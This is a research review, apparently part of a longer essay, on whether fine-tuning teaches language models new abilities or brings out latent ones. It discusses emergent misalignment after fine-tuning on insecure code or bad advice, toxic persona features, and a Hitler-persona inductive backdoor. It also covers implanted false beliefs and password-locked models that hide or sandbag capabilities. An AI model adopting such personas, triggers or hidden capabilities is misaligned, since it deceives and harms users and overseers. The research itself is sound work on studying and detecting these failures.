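Most of the implanted facts did well on all of these tests, and longer reasoning hardly weakened them. The exceptions were the egregiously false ones. For example, the model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

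A tougher kind of probe also separated plausible facts from implausible ones. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama and trained probes specifically to tell false from true. The probes identified most of the false facts, but none of the events after the end of the pretraining data and only two of the five earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts the probes identified as false, because the probes may have detected the style of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than normal web text does.

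To check whether the fine-tuned model was playing a role, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered simple questions much as the fine-tuned model did, but it dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept treating the fact as true. This rules out role-play that an instruction can start and stop. It may not rule out a role the model has practised on millions of words, which a single instruction might not interrupt. One of the features that the tougher probe relied on normally responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts partly as suppositions.

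The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can teach, but the evidence is stronger for some facts than for others. Llama already leaned towards some of the false recent events before training, because the researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. Across all 24 facts, the probability that the model gave to the false version before training was a good predictor of how well it took hold (r² near 0.6 on most measures). The facts that took hold best were therefore often ones to which the model already gave a fairly high probability, and the facts most certain to be new to it took hold least securely.

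Even when a belief is definitely new, the model mostly relies on existing knowledge to apply it. Llama had already learned that hotter ovens wear out sooner and burn people more badly, so training only had to change one number, the oven temperature, for the model to infer these consequences. The wide effects of an implanted fact are therefore an unreliable measure of how much the model learned. The weight update can also be small, since rank-1 LoRA successfully implanted the beliefs after ten passes through the documents.

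### Flipped labels

An older version of this test reverses labels instead of contradicting the model's facts. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues put solved examples with reversed labels in the prompt, so that a glowing film review might count as negative. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%, as large models did. Small models' scores fell only slightly, because they kept using the labels' normal meanings. GPT-3 models scored near 50% even when every example was reversed, so the examples had stopped them from relying on the normal meanings without getting them to use the reversed ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) ran a similar test on small models, using reversed labels that conflicted with the answers the models gave without examples. Its subtitle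 says that such models "cannot flip their labels".

A model fine-tuned on reversed sentiment labels that scores 5% against the correct labels can tell good reviews from bad ones as well as a model trained on normal labels that scores 95%. Fine-tuning taught it only to swap the two labels, and the rest comes from pretraining. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and probes could still recover the right answers from the models' activations.

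Reversing the reward in reinforcement learning is a cruder intervention than swapping two labels, because it doesn't specify which wrong answer the model should give. Wu, Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for wrong answers to their arithmetic problems, and its performance quickly collapsed. Each problem has endless wrong answers, and any of them would earn the reward. The collapse doesn't show that correct rewards had been teaching arithmetic, because rewarding failure would suppress an old skill as readily as a new one.

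When a model resists a target, as small models do with reversed labels and Llama did with inverse cube gravity, the resistance measures how firmly pretraining established the opposite. Resistance to one target isn't evidence that the model already knew the ones it accepts more easily. Llama readily accepted that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, which it can't have known beforehand because it never happened.

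## Does wide generalisation from narrow training show an existing disposition?

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model only on insecure code, and it then starts recommending crimes to people who ask how to make money. The training examples contained nothing about crime or money, so they can't have specified this behaviour. The natural conclusion is that fine-tuning activated a disposition the model acquired in pretraining. This resembles the argument from needing few labels, but it depends on what the examples contain rather than how many there are.

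### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

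The insecure-code experiments also included two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because the code was identical and only the apparent intent behind it differed. A model needs a lot of prior knowledge to notice that difference.

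Later results make that control less clear-cut. When Dubiński and colleagues made the test questions resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset and found that it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the original data and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. Perhaps a smaller model is worse at using the stated purpose.

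The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can show it too. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice instead of code, and it gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were still coherent.

### The toxic persona

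In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened these one at a time.

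The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Some of these characters are likely to give bad advice, so making the model more like them lowers the fine-tuning loss. But they also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to as well.

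Reinforcement learning results also support the view that the disposition already existed. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers in one subject at a time, and it often became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it can hardly describe a whole character. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", names that presumably came from earlier training text.

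Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. This is only weak evidence for an existing disposition, because rank-1 updates could also implant false facts in Llama.

Two results count against the explanation that fine-tuning just wears away the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It started out without general misalignment and became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after the same supervised fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. The correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged only about 0.3 on the two larger question sets, so the misaligned models hadn't simply gone back to behaving like base models.

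### Is it the same disposition every time?

If training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code bring out the same disposition, they should change a model's activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took models trained on different datasets and extracted a direction from each that could increase or reduce misalignment. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

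Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this similarity came largely from the data's format, because the datasets all consisted of people asking for advice. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. At least in that model, the two datasets don't seem to cause misalignment through a single shared direction.

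Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would produce bad answers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test question were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They conclude that the model is generalising from its data in an ordinary way, not acquiring a general evil persona. For comparison, they told models that had not been fine-tuned to be evil, and found no consistent link between distance and harmfulness.

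This is good evidence against a switch that affects every question equally. It is weaker evidence against an existing disposition, because questions that resemble the training data could be better at triggering one. The difference between fine-tuning and evil prompts also doesn't appear in every model. Olmo's correlation was −0.66 when it was told to be evil and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

### A general change may just be easier to learn

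Training could also spread a behaviour widely because nothing in the data tells the model where to stop. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is

s = −4 + a + b · m

Here m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, a and b start at 0, and σ(s) is the probability of bad advice. Researchers train the model only on bad medical advice. Since m is always 1 in the training data, gradient descent raises a and b by the same amount:

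| Increase in a and in b | Bad medical advice | Bad advice on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

After fine-tuning, the model gives bad advice on other topics half the time, although it started with no particular inclination to do so. A narrow solution exists (raising b by 8 and leaving a unchanged), but training doesn't reach it. The narrow solution would need a larger change to the weights, since the sum of the squared changes is 64 instead of 32.

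*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for real models. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved substantially better elsewhere.

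Two other findings closely resemble the toy model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. The table shows the narrow task being learned first too, even though a single process drives both columns. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rates of bad behaviour inside and outside the training subject are often linearly related after a transformation similar to undoing σ. The line was steeper, meaning that the behaviour spread more, when researchers trained only a few early layers instead of a few late ones. So how broadly the model changes depends partly on how researchers train it, as well as on what it was like beforehand.

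But the toy model explains only why bad advice spreads to new topics, not why a model trained on insecure code starts doing something different, like praising dictators. The coding data doesn't connect the two behaviours, so the connection most likely comes from pretraining, where the model read about people who do both.

An experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) shows this more clearly. Dubiński and colleagues describe its training set as about 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When later questions asked for that format, GPT-4.1 acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' own runs, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. A preference for general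 solutions may help explain why the model adopted a whole character instead of memorising 90 answers, but it could adopt this one only because it already knew who Hitler was.

### Finding the disposition before fine-tuning

The case for elicitation would be stronger if researchers could find the disposition before fine-tuning and show that fine-tuning depends on it. Nadaf tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

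Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and a model that can't learn to give bad medical advice would not be expected to generalise from it.

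Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They used a misaligned model's answers to find a small set of weights that supported the bad behaviour but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set those weights to zero in the original model and then fine-tuned it. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Weights found with one subject often worked for another, and removing random weights had no such effect. This shows that the broad change relies on parts of the model that existed before fine-tuning, but not that those parts amounted to a disposition, because they could be general-purpose weights that training can easily use.

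Both studies started from models that had already had instruction training, so neither can show that the relevant structure came from pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B and found a direction for "evil" within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding that direction to the finished chat model still made its answers more evil. A model probably needs something like this to predict stories about villains. The direction's early appearance shows that some of the relevant structure was already there, but not how readily training on insecure code would bring it out.

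### Changing what the model reads

Researchers can also remove the suspected source from the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed in what it said about AI. On questions that offered an AI a good and a bad option, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad one 45% of the time. That fell to 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and to 9% when they added stories about well-behaved AI systems. So pretraining text can change how readily a model behaves badly, before any fine-tuning. But discussion of AI is probably not the only source of the bad choices, since the filtered model still made them nearly a third of the time. The filter left in text about human criminals and tyrants, which is at least as plausible a source. The questions measure only the disposition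 itself, so they don't show how far narrow training would spread it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used invented data with no harmful content. Their small model read sequences of made-up steps and had to pick out certain ones. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, such as the final step or the opening step. The model saw both kinds in pretraining, then learned to give only the first kind on every task. Finally, the researchers trained it to give the second kind on one task in one domain (a stand-in for a topic).

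The second kind of answer spread to other domains but much less to other tasks. Spread across domains therefore doesn't require a concept of evil. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if training easily extends a behaviour to new topics but needs some learned connection to produce different behaviours.

Pretraining still made a difference on the hardest task, where spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of second-kind answers in pretraining went from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Even at a 32.5% share, the model had plenty of practice at the behaviour before fine-tuning. A better test of the elicitation account would be to leave the second kind of answer out of pretraining entirely and see whether it spreads just as far.

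Comparing different models gives a rougher test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes datasets built to cause a chosen side effect, such as behaviour associated with the nineteenth century, in one small Qwen model. 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, including two from the Llama family. The models have different weights but were probably trained on much of the same text, so the shared effects suggest that side effects often follow connections in that text. The least predictable side effects carried over to all five models only 53% of the time, so some probably depend on quirks of a particular model.

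### Why breadth says little about skills

Emergent misalignment is evidence about dispositions because the model already had the underlying ability. Any large chat model can write a villain's reply if someone asks for one in a story. Fine-tuning changes how often the model answers that way without being asked. For a skill, we need to know whether the model could do the task at all before fine-tuning, and wide generalisation doesn't settle that. Unlocking one hidden skill in a password-locked model often unlocked others, but a newly taught skill can spread too. A model that has just learned to multiply will get better at working out areas, prices and percentages.

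A narrow effect doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model something new, either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%.

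In the toy model, adding good answers on other topics would have a similar effect, because it would push a back down and leave b to produce the behaviour. The harmless examples narrow the range of situations that trigger the behaviour, but the behaviour itself can still go well beyond anything in the training data.

Many clear cases of elicitation are narrow. If a model has partly learned that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District, fine-tuning can make it name the capital reliably while changing almost nothing else.

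## Why do the tests disagree about the same model?

Each diagnostic can go wrong in its own ways, so it makes sense to apply several to the same gain and compare the results. Few studies have done this. In those that have, one test often points to elicitation while another points to teaching, usually because the tests measured different things.

### Five tests of reinforcement learning on maths

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied five tests to small Qwen models that they trained on maths. They didn't apply all five to the same model, which makes the results harder to compare.

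Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what changed inside a model. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, which makes it hard to follow one feature through training, so the team trained a single autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its later versions.

Most of this work used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model earned a reward only if its answer was right and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. The researchers scored it with a strict grader that demanded the wrapper and a lenient one that accepted a right answer in any format:

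| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short training run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Training more than tripled the strict score but raised the lenient score by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. On one problem, the untrained model worked out the right answer, 7. After training, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

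Training most amplified the features that respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. When Du and colleagues added these features to the untrained model's activations, it did slightly better than the trained model. This is good evidence that the short training run mostly elicited a way of presenting answers. They count the operators as formatting too, which is debatable, since a model that writes more operators may be writing out more of its working.

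The model's apparent plateau came from the training schedule, which had lowered the learning rate. With a constant rate and 2,000 more steps, the lenient score reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the untrained model in that test. The strict score rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers had the wrapper. If only the format had improved, the strict score would have been about 0.300 × 0.983, or 29.5%. So format explains roughly 25 of the 36 points gained on the strict score, and the other 11 came from more correct answers.

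Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, though the evidence is thin. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, where 11 points would be 13 extra right answers. Chance could plausibly produce that difference. The model could also have scored higher by writing less after its answer, because the lenient grader takes the last number in the text when it finds no wrapper.

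For repeated sampling, they switched to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. On average, 23.5% of its single attempts were right, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts, so lucky guesses can't explain much of its success. That suggests elicitation, although 29 problems are too few to rule out exceptions. If one in ten of the problems gained through reinforcement learning were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

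This doesn't contradict the 11-point gain, which was for the Instruct model. Du and colleagues don't report sampling the untrained Instruct model on the problems it solved only after training, so it may have been able to solve those before training too.

Another experiment seems to point towards teaching. Du and colleagues identified a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Switching them off cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features to stay active in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues suggest that these features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the base model.

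The paper doesn't name the model behind the 34 points, and the figure is far larger than either of the Instruct model's gains under lenient scoring. If it includes gains from formatting, we shouldn't expect arithmetic features to recover most of it.

The fifth test put solved examples in the base model's prompt. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the base model from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. By this test, the GSM8K gain was nearly all elicitation, while almost two-thirds of the MATH-500 gain remains unexplained. But the same examples lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score to 45.0%. They may have held both models back, so the unexplained part isn't necessarily a new skill.

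### Training only the output layer

A language model's last layer, the output layer, is a matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, trained only this matrix and froze everything before it. They reasoned that training the output layer can change which tokens the model outputs but not what the earlier layers compute, so any gain it recovers must be superficial.

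They started from Llama 2 base models and trained the output layer to copy the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the version that had been through full post-training. This removed all the toxic and unsafe answers in their tests, just as full training had. On average, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness but only 58% of the gain in maths:

| Llama 2 on GSM8K | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
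|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with a general chat prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| New output layer only | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% |

One problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it set out the correct steps and got 204, 160 and 330 dollars, but added them up to 894 instead of 694. Llama 2 Chat got 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial.

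Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K. Other ways of adapting the model scored much higher relative to program length. The researchers see no reason to count only knowledge that a linear layer can extract as superficial.

I think they are right about the method. Training the output layer can't fix a carried digit that earlier layers got wrong, whereas a prompt or a small adapter can affect the computation at every layer. So failure to recover a skill by training the output layer is weak evidence that the model lacked it. The output layer is also a large update. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many as the smallest TinyLoRA updates that researchers have used as evidence of elicitation.

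But the reply doesn't show that Llama 2's maths gain was elicitation. Olmo 3 is a much newer model and may have started with far more mathematical ability. On Llama 2, the chat prompt and the LIMA training did worse than the output layer, although neither was designed to bring out maths. A fairer test would search for short programs on Llama 2 itself, using maths examples. If a program of a few kilobytes reached Llama 2 Chat's score, Chen and colleagues' conclusion would be hard to defend.

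### Facts that only one test finds

Gekhman and colleagues applied a probe and repeated sampling to the same factual questions. Only the probe succeeded on 9% of them. The share was still 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%, so the result doesn't depend much on bad luck in sampling.

The reverse was more common. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of the questions, but when the researchers used the probe to choose among the samples, they got a right answer for only 23.7%. So for about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a right answer but the probe ranked a wrong one first.

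Neither test is simply better, because they can err in opposite directions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the answers only sampling found could be guesses. The probe can miss facts the model knows, since it succeeds only if it ranks a right answer first, sometimes among hundreds of names. The facts that both tests find are the strongest candidates for latent knowledge.

### How each test can go wrong

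In the table below, a false positive means classifying something new as already in the model, and a false negative means classifying something already in the model as new.

| Diagnostic | What it holds fixed | What counts as already there | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Base model and training recipe | Whatever a few labels bring out | A simple new rule made of familiar concepts | A hidden skill that needs hundreds of one-letter labels |
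| Bits (EDL) | Base model and training recipe | A large gain from few bits | A simple new rule | A latent skill trained with an inefficient recipe |
| Trainable parameters | Nearly all the weights | Whatever a tiny update brings out | A new way of combining old knowledge | A skill outside the few directions the update can use |
| Output layer only | Everything before the last layer | Whatever a new choice of words brings out | Something new that fits in millions of output weights | A skill that needs changes in earlier layers |
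| Repeated sampling | All the weights and the number of attempts | Any answer that turns up | A lucky guess | A fact the model stores but never writes |
| Probe | All the weights | Whatever a simple classifier can read | A task the classifier learned from its own labels | A skill that needs written steps |
| Comparing internals | The texts both models read | A gain that leaves the machinery in place | A new fact stored by a tiny edit | A change of manner that alters nearly every weight |
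| Learning speed | The training run | Items the model learns early | An answer that is easy to guess | A rare or long answer |
| Bad labels | Everything except the labels' accuracy | A gain that survives bad labels | A gain from "wrong" labels that were right | A latent skill that needs accurate feedback |
| Breadth | The narrow training data | Behaviour the data doesn't contain | A new skill that is useful in many places | A fact that fine-tuning surfaces without other effects |

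Two tests can also agree because they measure nearly the same thing. Sampling and learning speed agreed about the medical codes that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi studied, but both largely reflect the probability the model gave the correct code before fine-tuning. Agreement between sampling and a test that trains on bad labels, for example, would be more informative.

### Different budgets and starting points

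Any of these conclusions can change with the number of attempts allowed or the length of training. Some of the 29 problems in Du and colleagues' study seem out of reach after eight attempts, but all are within reach after 64. In the made-up grammar experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues classified every step the model wrote as training went on. Early successes came mostly from single steps it had practised in pretraining, so anyone who stopped at iteration 5,000 would have seen almost nothing but elicitation. Shortcuts that combined several steps in sequence became more common from about that point and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500.

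Tests can also disagree because researchers put more effort into some methods than others. Hofstätter and colleagues reported that activation steering failed to recover skills that fine-tuning recovered. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a better steering method that matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, so the earlier failure was a limit of the earlier steering method.

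Researchers who reach opposite conclusions may both be right if they started with different models. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), two models received the same reinforcement learning data. The first had learned separately to recall memorised information and to use information in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead of its earlier version even at 512 attempts. The second had already trained on tasks that combined both skills, and its earlier version caught up within about 32 attempts. The reinforcement learning probably taught the first model something and made the second more reliable.

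Tests of the same model can disagree because they use different baselines. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from a single unfinished pretraining checkpoint, with and without supervised fine-tuning first. With supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved the model's success rate on single attempts but not over many attempts. Without supervised fine-tuning, it improved both, at least up to 32 attempts. The paper's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions. Whether the model "already knew" the solutions therefore depends on whether the baseline is the model before or after supervised fine-tuning.

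Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the dispute over reinforcement learning to how well pretraining covers the tasks studied. Studies that find no gain at 128 attempts mostly use ordinary maths and code, which pretraining covers well, while those that find large gains mostly use synthetic tasks that it hardly covers.

### Different targets

Chen and colleagues applied one method to one pair of models and got opposite results for safety and maths, most likely because the safety test measured a disposition and the maths test measured a skill. Once a model has begun a reply with a refusal, the rest follows fairly easily. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. In a maths problem, however, one wrong digit near the end makes the answer wrong.

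It isn't useful to ask whether Llama 2 Chat's post-training taught or elicited something without naming the behavior or knowledge in question. A researcher who tests refusals and another who tests arithmetic can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right. For facts, a third kind of target, sampling and probes work fairly well, but a count of training labels for the whole task can hide large differences between individual facts.

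### Format and contamination

Two tests can disagree about the same model when one penalises badly formatted answers and the other doesn't. With the formatting penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored only 5% before training, so nearly everything it could do afterwards looked new. Repeated sampling partly avoids this problem, because the model needs only one correct, well-formatted answer in 64 attempts. Putting solved examples in the prompt also helps, because they show the model the format. Researchers can remove much of the confusion by scoring answers with and without the penalty, as Du and colleagues did, before running any other test.

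Contamination tends to make the tests agree. If a model has memorised the benchmark answers, it will need few labels, succeed when sampled many times and improve even with bad rewards. The tests disagree only when researchers try new problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their before-and-after comparison on two other tasks because their models' post-training data included GSM8K and IFEval examples. Du and colleagues' 29 problems also come from GSM8K, so new problems of the same difficulty would help check their sampling result.

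### An experiment that would score the tests

No published study seems to have checked several of these tests on fine-tuning gains where it was already known whether the model had learned something new. Some work on removing knowledge comes close. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) applied a range of tests, including two kinds of probe, to a single model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. A comparison on one model can show that tests conflict, but not how often each is right.

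Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, controlled what small models learned in pretraining, then tested them using probes, relearning speed and the removal of individual neurons. In one experiment, they trained a model out of writing stories with plot twists and compared it with a model that had never seen twists. Both wrote twists in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the first model wrote them in 56% of stories and the second in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%, so relearning speed distinguished the two models only early on. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from about 16 stories each and are quite uncertain. The researchers mainly asked whether fine-tuning removes a capability, and they didn't calculate error rates for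 their tests.

The best template for scoring comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar text without those facts, then checked how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups. A common measure of word overlap with the right answer had an AUC of 0.79. But these tests cover only facts, and they measure what a model knows at one moment, not where a gain came from.

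Researchers could extend this design to fine-tuning gains in four steps:

1. Pretrain several groups of small models on text that differs only in the target. One group would never see it, one would learn it fully, one would learn it and then receive a password lock, and one would learn only its parts. The targets should include invented facts, a rule such as combining string functions, and a harmless disposition.
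2. Fine-tune every model to the same final score, and record the labels, bits and trainable parameters it needed. Sample and probe each base model beforehand, with all budgets fixed in advance.
3. Calculate how well each diagnostic separates the models that had the target from those that never saw it. Report the group that learned only the parts separately.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with an unfamiliar answer format, and again with some test answers planted in pretraining, to see which diagnostics each problem misleads.

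With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.79 would have an uncertainty of about ±0.12. That is precise enough to tell a good diagnostic from a useless one, but not to rank two good ones. The comparison should be manageable for small models, since Dorna and colleagues released more than 450. The most useful result would be a list of diagnostics that make the same mistakes, because combining two tests helps much less if both fail on the same models.

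## Is there always a fact about whether a skill was already there?

If a model learned the parts of a skill in pretraining but never the whole, researchers can run a perfectly controlled experiment, know everything about the model's training text, and still disagree about whether it had the skill before fine-tuning. They disagree because there are several competing definitions of "having a skill."

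Suppose a base model adds two numbers correctly 99% of the time and follows written instructions. Asked for 23 × 14, it answers 37, which is the sum. After fine-tuning on a few thousand multiplication problems, it answers 322. Could it multiply before fine-tuning?

### A prompt that doesn't supply the skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative range of inputs, and as possessing the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary isn't.

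For multiplication, the equivalent of the dictionary would be a table of all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. Suppose the equivalent of the translator, "You are an expert mathematician", doesn't help. A third prompt falls in between: "To find 23 × 14, add up fourteen 23s and write down each running total." It contains no products, but it works fairly well, because a model that gets each of the 13 additions right 99% of the time reaches 322 about 88% of the time.

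To test whether this prompt supplies the skill, researchers could try it on another model that can add but has certainly never seen multiplication. That model would succeed too, which suggests that the prompt supplied whatever was missing. But a model that couldn't add would fail, which suggests that most of the skill has to be in the model already. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use, so the answer depends on which one researchers choose.

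It is harder still to show that a model lacks a capability, because one successful prompt is enough to prove otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so a million random attempts would almost certainly miss a password of that length. Greenblatt and colleagues count a capability as hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. A locked skill can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from the person who set the password, though the model has it either way.

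They also point out that their definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model needs explicit training. This boundary between old and new skills is hard to defend, because steering can involve learning more numbers than fine-tuning does. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which researchers often find by training, as Venhoff and colleagues did. TinyLoRA, a fine-tuning method, can work by training only 13.

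### What would it mean for a model to try?

People who can do something often fail at it because they aren't trying. Since the early twentieth century, many philosophers have therefore analysed ability as what someone would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to models. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

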